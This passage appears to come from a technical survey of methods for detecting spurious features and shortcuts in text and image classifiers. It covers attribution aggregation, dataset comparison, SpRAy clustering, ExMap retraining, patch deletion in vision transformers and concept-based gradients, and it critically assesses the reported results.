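Adding up a word's scores favours common words, and averaging them favours rare ones. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) explain in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that a word like "the" has a little noise in its score at each occurrence, which adds up to a large total over a whole corpus. A word that occurs only once has a high average if that one score happens to be high.

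Here is an invented example, with scores for the class "positive":

| Word | Occurrences | Sum | Mean | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,000 | 100 | 0.02 | −4.38 |
| Freeman | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | −1.96 |
| superb | 150 | 52.5 | 0.35 | −1.85 |
| gondola | 2 | 1.2 | 0.60 | −4.15 |

The sum puts "the" first and the mean puts "gondola" first. The last column uses a correction from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*:

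log(mean score) − λ / log(1 + c),

where c is the number of occurrences and λ sets the strength of the penalty, here 4. For "gondola" this is −0.51 − 3.64, and for "Freeman" it is −1.20 − 0.75, so the two words change places. (Wang and colleagues also divide the means by their total over the vocabulary, which does not affect the order if the total is positive.)

The result depends a good deal on λ. When Wang and colleagues raised it from 4 to 10, 22 of their top 50 words changed. The formula also fails if the mean is negative, because a negative number has no logarithm. A simpler correction is to divide each sum by the number of occurrences plus a constant, such as 10. This gives 0.29 for "Freeman" and 0.10 for "gondola", and it works whether the sum is positive or negative.

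Mor and colleagues take a different approach. Their scores come from Anchor, a method that calls a word an anchor if the prediction usually survives when the word stays and random other words change. They assume that only a fraction α of anchors are real, and score each word by

(1/α) × (its share of all anchors) − (1/α − 1) × (its share of all other words).

If α is 0.5, and "the" makes up 4% of the anchors and 5% of the other words, it scores 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. If "Freeman" makes up 3% of the anchors and 0.1% of the other words, it scores 0.059. An auditor could use the same formula with gradients by counting a word as an anchor whenever its gradient score is among the top few in a text.

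None of these corrections separates "Freeman" from "superb". Both words matter to the classifier, and only one of them should.

### Comparing two datasets

An auditor can read the list and pick out the words that should not matter, but there may be very few of them. When Wang and colleagues ranked the words that mattered most to a BERT classifier on SST-2, their annotators considered only one of the top 50 a shortcut. The researchers therefore built a pipeline that filters the list in two further steps:

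1. Importance extraction. BERT makes its prediction from a marker at the start of the text. For each token, take the attention weight with which the last layer copies information from that token to the marker, averaged over the heads. Multiply it by the probability of the predicted class, and make it negative if the prediction is "negative". Then average over the word's occurrences and correct for frequency.
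2. Comparison across datasets. Run the same model on a second dataset for the same task. Rescale the scores on each dataset to run from 0 to 1, subtract the second set from the first, and rank the words by the difference.
3. Knowledge-aware perturbation. Replace each remaining suspect with synonyms, which come from word embeddings and the databases WordNet and DBpedia. Discard the word if the model's accuracy on the sentences that contain it hardly changes.

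Suppose "superb" scores 0.95 on film reviews and 0.90 on restaurant reviews, while "Freeman" scores 0.85 and 0.20. Comparing the scores puts "Freeman" far above "superb" on the list of suspect words. But it also puts "ambitious" high on the list, because the word is rare in restaurant reviews, even though it is real praise for a film. The third step is meant to remove such words by testing synonyms. A synonym of "ambitious" should support the same prediction, whereas a synonym of a shortcut word may not.

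In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. The review still contained "bread" later on, so the model may have been close to undecided. The test can also miss a shortcut when both words predict a negative label in the training data, because swapping them then doesn't change the prediction.

This pipeline uses the second dataset and the synonyms in place of labelled examples of spurious features. The third step also needs ordinary class labels to compute accuracy.

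#### The precision figures

Three annotators judged each flagged word by whether it determined the sentiment of some sample sentences. If it did not, it counted as a shortcut. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 words that passed as shortcuts after each step:

| Dataset | Extraction | Comparison | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
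| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Each step helped, but these figures only measure whether the words are irrelevant to sentiment. Most dictionary words are irrelevant to sentiment, so a random list would also score well. The value of the figures therefore depends on how well the first step shows that the model uses the words. Masking the confirmed shortcuts at test time changed accuracy on other datasets by less than 0.4 points. This is weak evidence either way, because many of these words, such as the kitchen brands "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex", are probably rare in those datasets.

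A test on short biographies is more convincing. The classifier had to tell surgeons from other physicians, and most female surgeons and male physicians were missing from the data, so gender predicted occupation. Six of the method's ten highest-ranked words were on a list of 12 gendered words drawn up beforehand, and nine of the 12 were in its top 50.

#### Attention or gradients

The main pipeline of Wang and colleagues takes its importance scores from attention. They used IG only in one additional experiment, where it performed about as well. With IG, precision in the top 50 was 34% on SST-2 and 60% on Yelp, compared with 32% and 56% with attention. Among later papers, *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) correctly describes the main pipeline as using attention scores, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava describe it as an analysis of model attributions and cite the paper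 that introduced IG.

So the pipeline also works with gradients, and signed gradient scores have an advantage over attention weights. Attention weights are never negative, so the sign in step 1 comes entirely from the prediction. If the classifier labels a review positive despite the word "dull", the attention score for "dull" counts as evidence for "positive", while a signed score such as IG can count as evidence against it.

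#### When both datasets share the shortcut

The comparison can only expose a shortcut that is missing from one of the datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this is rarely the case when the shortcut comes from the way people label data. If an auditor compared MNLI with another dataset that crowdworkers wrote under similar instructions, negation words such as "never" would probably score high in both and pass as genuine. A rating such as "3 out of 10" would also go undetected in a comparison between two film review websites.

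A large difference between datasets also does not show how much harm the shortcuts do. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, averaged IG scores over film, product and hotel reviews and over tweets, then measured how much the averages differed between each pair of domains. The correlation between this difference and the loss of accuracy from one domain to the other was 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04 in three versions of the test. One version compared only words that occur in both domains, which left mostly general words such as "great" and "terrible" and removed the domain-specific words most likely to be shortcuts.

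### Comparing scores with word-label statistics

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, need no second dataset. They compare IG scores with a statistic of the training data called local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y)),

where p(w, y) is how often word w occurs with label y. For each label, they treat the 5% of words with the highest LMI as potential shortcuts. If a text's highest-scoring words are among them, they suspect that the model is using a shortcut on that text.

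In 25% of the MNLI training examples, the word with the highest IG score was in the top 5%, and in 66%, at least one of the three highest-scoring words was. The figures for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, were 11% and 31%. Du and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on such words, but they do not report how often a random word would be in the top 5%.

That could be quite often, because LMI strongly favours common words. Suppose a word makes up 1% of all tokens, and half of its occurrences are in contradictions instead of the expected third. Its LMI is 0.005 × log 1.5, or about 0.002. A word that makes up 0.001% of the tokens and occurs only in contradictions has an LMI of about 0.00001. The top 5% therefore includes many function words and punctuation marks, which make up much of any text.

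A more suggestive finding was that in 76–96% of the MNLI examples, depending on the label, the highest-scoring word was in the second sentence, which the crowdworkers had written. A classifier that judges how two sentences relate should need both. However, the researchers computed IG only for the layers on top of BERT, and BERT's output for one word already contains information from the others, so a high score for a word in the second sentence may partly reflect the first.

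Here the class labels in the training data are used in place of the missing labels for spurious words, on the assumption that a word that predicts the class is suspicious. This is reasonable for MNLI, where single words should seldom decide the answer. In film reviews, it would wrongly flag words like "superb", which are legitimate evidence that a review is positive.

Du and colleagues combined this measure with a second one, based on how similar a text's IG scores after the first pass through the training data were to the final model's, since models tend to learn shortcuts early. An auditor rarely has a copy of the model from that stage. They then retrained BERT to be less confident on the examples that looked most like shortcuts. Its accuracy on HANS rose from 52.2% to 58.0%, but it also rose to 55.3% when they shuffled the shortcut measures among the examples, so about half of the gain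 did not depend on finding the right ones. On a set of difficult MNLI examples, the real measures raised accuracy from 75.4% to 77.1%, while the shuffled ones lowered it to 73.7%.

### Treating every high-scoring token as a shortcut

*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) skips the separation step and treats the three tokens with the highest IG scores in each training text as shortcuts. It then trains a new BERT to give similar predictions whether or not these tokens are masked. In place of labels, it relies only on the assumption that high-scoring tokens are shortcuts.

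The researchers acknowledge that this can mask a word like "excellent", which is what the classifier should be using. They therefore added a softer version. A small network sees only the three tokens and predicts the label. The more confident it is, the more likely the method is to mask them. These are the accuracies:

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Always mask | Mask by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
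| MNLI | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| HANS | 62.4% | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| FEVER | 85.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| FEVER, balanced for shortcut words | 55.1% | 55.1% | 59.2% |

Masking every time slightly lowered accuracy on the ordinary test sets and did not improve it on the balanced version of FEVER. The softer version avoided most of this loss, but it still cannot distinguish genuine words from spurious ones, because a small network may also be very confident after seeing a genuine word such as "excellent".

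The assumption is worse for an auditor than these accuracies suggest. The rule would produce suspects even for a classifier with no shortcuts, because every text would still have three highest-scoring tokens.

Harkare and colleagues make a similar assumption about the top quarter of each text's tokens, ranked by gradient times input, and train RoBERTa to depend on them less. When they tested the model on tweets, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell by 0.244 if they had penalised the high-scoring tokens and by 0.261 if they had penalised randomly chosen ones. On the other three domains, the choice of tokens made almost no difference. Penalising high-scoring tokens may therefore help slightly, but this doesn't show that the tokens are spurious.

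### Comparing a word's neighbours before and after training

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, use the pretrained model in place of labelled examples of spurious features. Before fine-tuning, a model such as RoBERTa has not seen the task's labels, so it can't have learned a shortcut from them. If fine-tuning moves the model's representation of a neutral word close to those of words of praise or blame, the word may have become a shortcut.

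The method feeds each word to the model on its own and finds the 100 words with the most similar internal representations, before and after fine-tuning. A classifier then predicts the class of each neighbour. The word's spurious score is

(1/100) × Σᵢ |f(old neighbour i) − f(new neighbour i)|,

where f is the predicted probability of one of the classes. No gradients are involved.

To test this, the researchers filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative. The neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "picture" before fine-tuning, and "flawed" and "disappointing" afterwards. The spurious score for "movie" was 67.4 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for "film". When they trained on unfiltered reviews, "movie" scored only 0.09.

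For those scores, the classifier f was trained on unfiltered data, which an auditor does not have. To look for natural shortcuts, the researchers used the suspect model itself as f. On SST-2, annotators judged 53% of the top 50 words to be spurious, compared with the 32% that Wang and colleagues reported for a different model. Precision was 43% on a dataset of toxic comments and 40% on unfiltered Amazon reviews.

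Some of the flagged words are puzzling. The confirmed shortcuts on SST-2 include "not", which any competent sentiment classifier has to use. For toxic comments, the list starts with "Canada", a plausible shortcut, but then includes "witches", "sprites", "rites" and "pitches", perhaps because they are spelled like an insult. The method also looks at each word without context and, as Chew and colleagues note, misses associations from pretraining. If RoBERTa already linked "Freeman" with good films, fine-tuning on reviews might hardly change how the model represents the name.

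### Pairing token scores with influential training examples

A list of words cannot show that a model judges by word overlap. To address this, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, also look at the training data. For each prediction, they find the most influential training examples, using either similarity to the input or an estimate of how the prediction would change if the example counted for more in training. They then compute which tokens in those examples were responsible for the influence, for instance from the gradient of the influence with respect to each token. They count which of these tokens appear most often, or look at the highlighted examples directly.

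This works better than scoring the input when every word in the input is part of the shortcut, as in HANS. MNLI's training examples also contain words that occur in only one of the two sentences, so if the method highlights mainly shared words there, word overlap is a plausible shortcut. The top token was a shared word in 38–81% of cases, depending on the variant, compared with 17% for a random token.

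The method also found numerical ratings in IMDB reviews. Changing the ratings to contradict the reviews flipped 38% of BERT's predictions, so the model relied on them. A number from 1 to 10 was among the top five tokens for 64% of the reviews with plain gradients, 78% with IG, and 98% with a combination of influence estimates and gradients. Two other combinations reached only about 50%.

For both experiments, the researchers chose test examples that contained a shortcut they already knew about. These examples stand in for the missing labels, and selecting them takes almost the same knowledge as labelling them. An auditor could start from ordinary mistakes instead, which requires only class labels. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this with tweets labelled for toxicity and found "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Masking "white" flipped 33% of the predictions on tweets that contained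 it, and masking "!" flipped 8%, compared with 2% for a random token. The model evidently relied on these tokens, but "white" and "trash" may both come from the insult "white trash", in which case only some of the reliance is spurious. (A later section covers how to confirm both reliance and spuriousness.)

In a small study, nine graduate students tried to find words that the researchers had planted in film reviews. They looked at ten misclassified reviews per task and could try their own inputs on the model. They identified 4% of the planted words when they saw only the influential training examples, 32% with IG scores for the input, and 47% with the combined method.

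## Clustering attribution maps to find a model's strategies on images

An auditor can average the scores for "Freeman" over 200 reviews because it is the same word in each. But in images, the pixel 40 rows down and 60 columns across may show a sail in one photograph and sky in the next, so its average score over many photographs has no clear meaning.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the example of a network that recognises ships. In some photographs the wheelhouse scores highest, and in others the sails or the bow. The average of all the maps just highlights the centre of the picture, where the ships are. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reading people's reactions.)

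Lapuschkin and colleagues' Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters whole attribution maps by similarity, so an auditor can look at a few examples from each cluster instead of thousands of separate maps. If a model recognises some horses by the animal and others by a mark in the corner of the picture, the maps should form two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the pattern behind each cluster a prediction strategy. SpRAy needs no group labels, although the auditor may use class labels to choose the images.

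### How SpRAy works

1. Choose a class, such as "horse", and compute an attribution map for that class on every image of interest. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size. This speeds up the later steps and makes small shifts in position matter less.
3. Build a graph in which each map is a point and similar maps have strong links.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph.
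5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest, find the biggest gap between neighbours, and count the eigenvalues below it. This is the number of clusters.
6. Assign each map to a cluster, look at the images in each one, and judge whether the highlighted feature should matter.

Delzer and Bender give the mathematics of steps 3 to 5. The similarity of two maps hᵢ and hⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / (2σ²)),

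where σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. One can also keep only each map's links to its nearest neighbours and set the rest to zero. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with each map's total similarity to the others, the matrix in step 4 is the graph Laplacian,

L = I − D⁻¹S.

If the graph consists of pieces with no links between them, L has one zero eigenvalue for each piece. Weak links between the pieces turn all but one of these zeros into small positive numbers.

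Suppose there are four photographs of horses, and the shrunken maps have only two cells, one for the middle of the picture and one for the lower left corner:

| Photograph | Middle | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With σ = 0.3, the similarity is 0.89 between A and B and between C and D, but below 0.001 for every other pair. If we leave out each map's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues are 0, about 0.001, and two values just under 2. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.001 has one sign for A and B and the opposite sign for C and D, which puts each pair in its own cluster. The average of the four maps is 0.5 in both cells, which resembles none of them.

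Clustering still depends on position, because the distance ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ compares maps cell by cell. Images need to line up within each cluster, though not across the whole set as averaging requires. Two maps that highlight the same hospital tag in opposite corners count as very different, so a tag that can appear anywhere would be spread over many small clusters. If a model uses a shortcut on every image of a class, there may be only one cluster, and the auditor has to notice the shortcut in the maps themselves.

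### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. Their first model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a deep neural network. Its maps for "horse" formed four clusters:

- The model responds to the horse and its rider.
- It responds to a source tag, a line of text that credits the photograph, in portrait-format pictures.
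- It responds to wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.
- It responds to the source tag in landscape-format pictures.

The tag probably takes up two clusters because resizing portrait and landscape maps to the same shape puts it in different cells, so an auditor can't assume that four clusters mean four distinct features.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. When the researchers cut it out, the classifier's output for "horse" dropped considerably, while the output of a deep network trained for the same task barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the classifier used the tag as a shortcut, which the cluster alone could not show. Clark and colleagues found that watermarks get high attribution scores even in networks that never learned to use them, so a cluster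 of tagged pictures could also form around a harmless tag.

The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual maps, so SpRAy only rediscovered it. Their second finding is better evidence that the method can find unknown features. The deep network accepts only square images, so software had padded the borders of the others. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy's eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had large gaps, and one of the clusters contained maps that highlighted the padding. The researchers had looked through maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on the padding.

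### From 20 classes to ImageNet

At ten minutes per class, an auditor would need about four weeks of full-time work to check the clusters for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier uses of SpRAy had mostly covered datasets of only a few hundred images. They extended SpRAy with an automatic measure of which classes contain artefacts that the model uses, so that a person can check those first. They applied their framework to ImageNet and to photographs of faces and skin lesions.

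After finding an artefact, they represent it as a direction in the network's internal representation, which the next section explains. They then either remove that direction from every image's representation, or add the artefact to images of all classes and continue training, so that it no longer indicates any one class.

Anders and colleagues also explain why natural shortcuts are harder to find than backdoors. An attacker usually adds a trigger to images of other classes and changes their labels, so a search for outliers among images with the same label can find the altered ones. A horse picture with a source tag still shows a horse, so it doesn't stand out. Because the tag appears alongside genuine evidence, it also tends to influence the output less than a trigger does.

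### Using the clusters to retrain the model

If the clusters really correspond to different strategies, they can replace the group labels that many repair methods require. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, tested this idea in three steps:

1. Compute LRP maps for the validation images and cluster them all together, regardless of class.
2. Treat each combination of a class and a cluster as a pseudo-group. If one cluster contains maps that highlight water, for example, "waterbird" plus that cluster should roughly match the waterbirds on water.
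3. Draw equally many images from each pseudo-group and retrain only the network's last layer on them. This is an existing repair method called deep feature reweighting (DFR).

The most informative comparison is with GEORGE, an older method that clusters the network's internal features instead of attribution maps. Chakraborty and colleagues combined both with DFR and measured worst-group accuracy:

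| Dataset | Original model | Features clustered | Maps clustered | True group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA hair colour | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, groups by background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, groups by second object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

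Most of the improvement comes from clustering and retraining, and very little from attribution. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 42.2 points when clustering used ordinary features and by 43.3 when it used attribution maps. The two methods differ by more than the variation over five training runs, but that variation doesn't reflect the size of the test set. If blond men are still the worst group on CelebA, the 1.1-point difference is about two photographs out of 180.

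The Waterbirds result is even weaker evidence about the clusters. The background does not predict the class in the validation images used for retraining, where 467 landbirds are on land and 466 on water, with 133 waterbirds on each. Retraining the last layer on randomly chosen pseudo-groups might have worked almost as well, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not report this control. Unlike these images, an auditor's held-out images usually have the same correlation as the training data. CelebA is a fairer test, because only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in its validation set are men.

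#### Whether group labels affected the tuning

DFR has a setting that limits the size of the last layer's weights. Chakraborty and colleagues chose it by accuracy on the worst pseudo-group, which requires no group labels. But they also tried at least nine map sizes, from 224 × 224 down to 3 × 3, and between 2 and 15 clusters with the simpler k-means algorithm. They clustered all classes together rather than separately because this gave better results. They do not report how they measured this or how they chose among the map sizes. If they used true worst-group accuracy, group labels influenced the results, and having more settings to try could explain a gain of one or two points.

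The choice of clustering algorithm made little difference on Waterbirds, where k-means gave 92.5% and spectral clustering 92.6%. The pseudo-groups also worked with another repair method, JTT, which gives extra weight to training examples that a first model got wrong. JTT reached 86.9% with pseudo-groups and 86.7% with true group labels for the validation set, compared with 62.5% without either.

In another test, the researchers removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images. Average accuracy was 44.2% for the original model, 73.2% after clustering features and 78.5% after clustering maps. The five-point gap between the two clustering methods is more encouraging. However, DFR with true group labels scored only 64.7%, so the test may partly measure how well a model classifies images without backgrounds.

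#### Two shortcuts at once

The benefit of attribution was much larger on the full UrbanCars dataset, with its two spurious features. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when one or both cues were unusual:

| How the last layer was retrained | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (original model) | 8.2 | 14.2 | 69.0 |
| With labels for the background | 0.3 | 29.2 | 33.2 |
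| With labels for the object | 16.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| With labels for both | 4.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| With clustered features | 7.0 | 15.4 | 63.4 |
| With clustered maps | 5.9 | 9.9 | 30.7 |

Using labels for only one of the cues roughly doubled the loss from the other, which is the problem Li and colleagues built the dataset to expose. Clustering the maps reduced all three losses, while clustering features hardly helped when both cues were unusual, possibly because the background and the object occupy different parts of the picture, so a map separates them even if the network's internal features mix them. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for using attribution, but the paper doesn't report variation between runs, and the same uncertainty about tuning applies.

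### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on small datasets in which the spurious feature matched the class 98% of the time. Most datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation together, so each rare group contained 10. In a "two-sided" version, the feature predicted both classes, so there were two rare groups. In a "one-sided" version, the feature was evenly split in one class, so there was one rare group.

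The researchers knew what the spurious feature was and tried many settings. The next table shows how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to each rare group really belonged there:

| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Two-sided version | One-sided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: is the small square dark or bright? | brightness of the background | 10 of 10; 9 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| CelebA: is the person smiling? | opacity of an added watermark | 6 of 30; 7 of 12 | no usable labels |
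| Camelyon17: does the tissue contain cancer? | colour cast that differs between hospitals | 8 of 11 in one class; none usable in the other | 9 of 11 |
| CelebA: is the person blond? | gender | no usable labels | no usable labels |

SpRAy was also tested on a natural dataset of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size correlates with its stage of growth. Between 63% and 97% of SpRAy's labels were correct, depending on the group.

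The method was reliable only on Squares, where the feature is simple and covers most of the picture. But labels too poor for retraining may still be good enough to make an auditor suspect a spurious feature. In the worst case, 6 of the 30 images were correct, whereas a random 30 from that class would have included fewer than one. The individual LRP maps for the smiling task also clearly highlighted the watermark, so an auditor could have noticed it by looking at a handful of them, without any clustering.

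#### Where the method went wrong

Delzer and Bender tried four clustering algorithms for the automatic part of SpRAy, and almost none of the results were usable, possibly because the groups differed so much in size. They got their best labels by plotting the maps in two dimensions and drawing the clusters by hand. However, UMAP, one of the two plotting programs, tended to break up the largest group, and someone who did not know the correct grouping might mistake the pieces for several strategies.

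SpRAy also found features that the researchers weren't looking for. Some Camelyon17 images had a black bar across them, and in the two-sided version these were all in the healthy class. The maps clustered by the bar instead of the colour cast. In the hair-colour task, they often clustered by background colour rather than gender. The study counts these cases as failures because the researchers had chosen the target feature in advance. An auditor might still want to know about the black bar, since it predicted the class and has nothing to do with cancer, but nobody tested whether the network relied on it.

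Delzer and Bender computed scores for the network's internal channels, which respond to particular patterns, rather than for the input pixels. The choice of layer made the biggest difference. For Squares, a middle layer gave cleaner clusters than a late one, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last two layers they tried. Maps that looked sensible to a person did not necessarily form good clusters. The maps had to be consistent within each group and different between groups.

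Delzer and Bender doubt that somebody who didn't know the spurious feature could have obtained the same labels. Much of the problem was probably that the exceptions were rare. When they coloured half of the zeros red in a demonstration on handwritten digits and left every other image white, the maps for "zero" formed two clear clusters. The source tag in the horse pictures was also fairly common, appearing in about a fifth of them. An auditor can therefore expect SpRAy to work best when a large part of a class has the feature and a large part does not.

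Small groups also limit what retraining can achieve. With eight training images per group, DFR raised average accuracy over the four groups of the two-sided Squares dataset only from 51.1% to 52.1%, even with true labels. For the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images, it rose from 72.5% to 82.7% with true labels and to 76.1% with SpRAy's. The most successful repair method in the study did not use group labels at all. It generates edited images that flip the model's prediction, and a person then judges whether the edit really changed the class. (In the experiments, a second network trained on balanced data stood in for the person.)

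### Brain scans without skulls

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used attribution maps to study skull-stripping, a standard step in processing brain scans that deletes everything outside the brain. Networks that detect Alzheimer's disease usually do better with this step. The researchers suspected that the networks were using the artificial edge that skull-stripping creates.

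They trained small networks on 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's and 990 scans of healthy people. Skull-stripping raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. They then turned the stripped scans into pure black and white at three brightness thresholds, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter, and trained new networks on them. These scored 78.1%, 79.6% and 81.6%, so a network can do nearly as well from shape alone. These scores do not prove that the original network used shape, but its LRP maps also mostly highlighted the edge of the brain.

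Those maps were averages over many scans. Averaging by position worked here because software had warped every brain to fit the same template, so each cell shows roughly the same part of the brain in every scan.

SpRAy added less than the averaged maps and the black-and-white scans, on which the researchers based their main conclusion. They compared the clusters for three networks in detail, and only one network's clusters matched the division between patients and healthy people. That network had been given black-and-white scans with the skull left in, and one of its clusters unexpectedly highlighted parts of the skull.

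A test on 759 scans from the researchers' own region was more revealing:

| Training scans | Accuracy on the original source | Accuracy on the local scans |
|---|---|---|
| With skull | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull-stripped | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, lowest threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull-stripped, black and white, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |

The advantage of skull-stripping almost disappeared, and the two black-and-white networks did little better than guessing. Tinauer and colleagues found that stripped brains from the two sources differed systematically in volume, which may explain the drop.

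It is debatable whether the outline of the brain is a spurious feature. Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, so the brain's shape carries information about the disease. Bell and Wang found four reasons for calling a correlation spurious. One of them, irrelevance to the task, does not clearly apply here, but another, failure to carry over to new data, does.

### Removing patches from a vision transformer

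Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use neither gradients nor clusters. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each one as a token, much as BERT treats pieces of words. The version they describe has 196 patches. It can also run with some of them missing, so the researchers delete one patch at a time and record how much the predicted probability of the correct class falls:

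Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ,

where ŷ is the probability for the full picture and ŷ₋ₖ is the probability without patch k. This takes 197 runs of the model per picture. Unlike IG, it requires no baseline, and it avoids the problem that a blacked-out patch may itself affect the prediction.

Two measures compare the influence of patches outside a rectangle around the object with the influence of those inside it. One divides the average influence outside by the average inside, and the other divides the maximum outside by the maximum inside. A result above 1 means the surroundings matter more than the object.

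Suppose the patches inside have an average influence of 0.002 and a maximum of 0.02. One of the 96 patches outside covers a watermark and has an influence of 0.04, and the rest have 0.0001 each. The ratio of the outside average to the inside average is about 0.26, which looks harmless, but the ratio of the maximums is 2. The ratio of the averages is also hard to interpret if the inside average is near zero or negative, which can happen because deleting a patch sometimes makes the model more confident.

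On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that networks with the same design differed considerably in how much they relied on an object's surroundings, depending on how they were trained. In some classes, several models relied strongly on features outside the object, such as watermarks, in many of the images.

The method scores each image separately, so it can flag a shortcut that is too rare to form a cluster. But like any method that deletes one patch at a time, it can miss redundant cues, such as a watermark that covers several patches.

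It also requires someone to draw a rectangle around the object in every picture. The rectangle does not label the spurious feature, but it replaces the judgement a person makes at the end of SpRAy with the rule that everything outside the object is suspect. This rule counts useful context outside the rectangle as spurious, and it would probably miss the watermark on ImageNet's cartons, which is likely to fall inside the rectangle.

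## Taking gradients with respect to concepts inside the model

Attribution maps work poorly for features that have no fixed place in the input. In CelebA's photographs, gender shows in the hair, jaw and make-up, and Delzer and Bender got no usable groups when they applied SpRAy to the dataset. Forest backgrounds pose the same problem because forest doesn't occupy the same pixels in every image. But a network that relies on such a feature must represent it internally, and an auditor can compute gradients with respect to that representation instead of the pixels.

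Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, which means a fixed pattern of activations that gets stronger when the input contains more of the concept. Suppose a layer has three activations, the pattern for "vegetation" is (2, 1, 0) and the pattern for "wings" is (0, 1, 2). An image with activations (4, 3, 2) then contains two units of vegetation and one of wings, because

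2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 2) = (4, 3, 2).

Let aⱼ be the activations, uₖ the amount of concept k, and wₖⱼ the numbers in its pattern. By the chain rule, the output F changes with the amount of the concept at the rate

∂F/∂uₖ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂aⱼ × wₖⱼ.

If the gradient with respect to the three activations is (1, 0, 0.5), the derivative is 2 for vegetation and 1 for wings. Multiplying by the amounts gives scores of 4 and 1. This is gradient times input, with concepts in place of pixels. (Head-based Token Attribution also looks inside the model, but it still gives its scores to tokens.)

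To find the patterns, some methods need examples of a concept that somebody has already named, so they don't help the auditor find an unknown shortcut. Two other methods need no labels.

### Two ways to find concepts without labels

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) works on a table A with one row of activations for each of many image patches. It looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that minimise

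½ × ‖A − UWᵀ‖²,

where no entry of U or W may be negative. Each column of W is the pattern for one concept, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one patch. Since the amounts can't be negative, the method has to build each patch by adding concepts together, which tends to produce patterns for recognisable parts of a scene. To find out what a concept means, the auditor looks at the patches that contain most of it. The activations must not be negative either, so NMF is usually applied just after a ReLU.

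A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reproduce another model's activations. It first computes a long list of feature values f from the activations a, and then rebuilds a from them:

a ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ × vᵢ + b,

where vᵢ is the pattern for feature i and b is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature values, which drives most of them to zero for any given input. The list is usually much longer than the list of activations. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used 49,152 features for 768 activations in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

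With NMF, an auditor can extract ten or so concepts from a few thousand patches. A sparse autoencoder needs far more data and computing, but it can separate thousands of concepts. Others have already published trained autoencoders for some open language models. Both methods only approximate the activations, and the patterns they find may not mean anything to a person.

### The gradient-probe bias score

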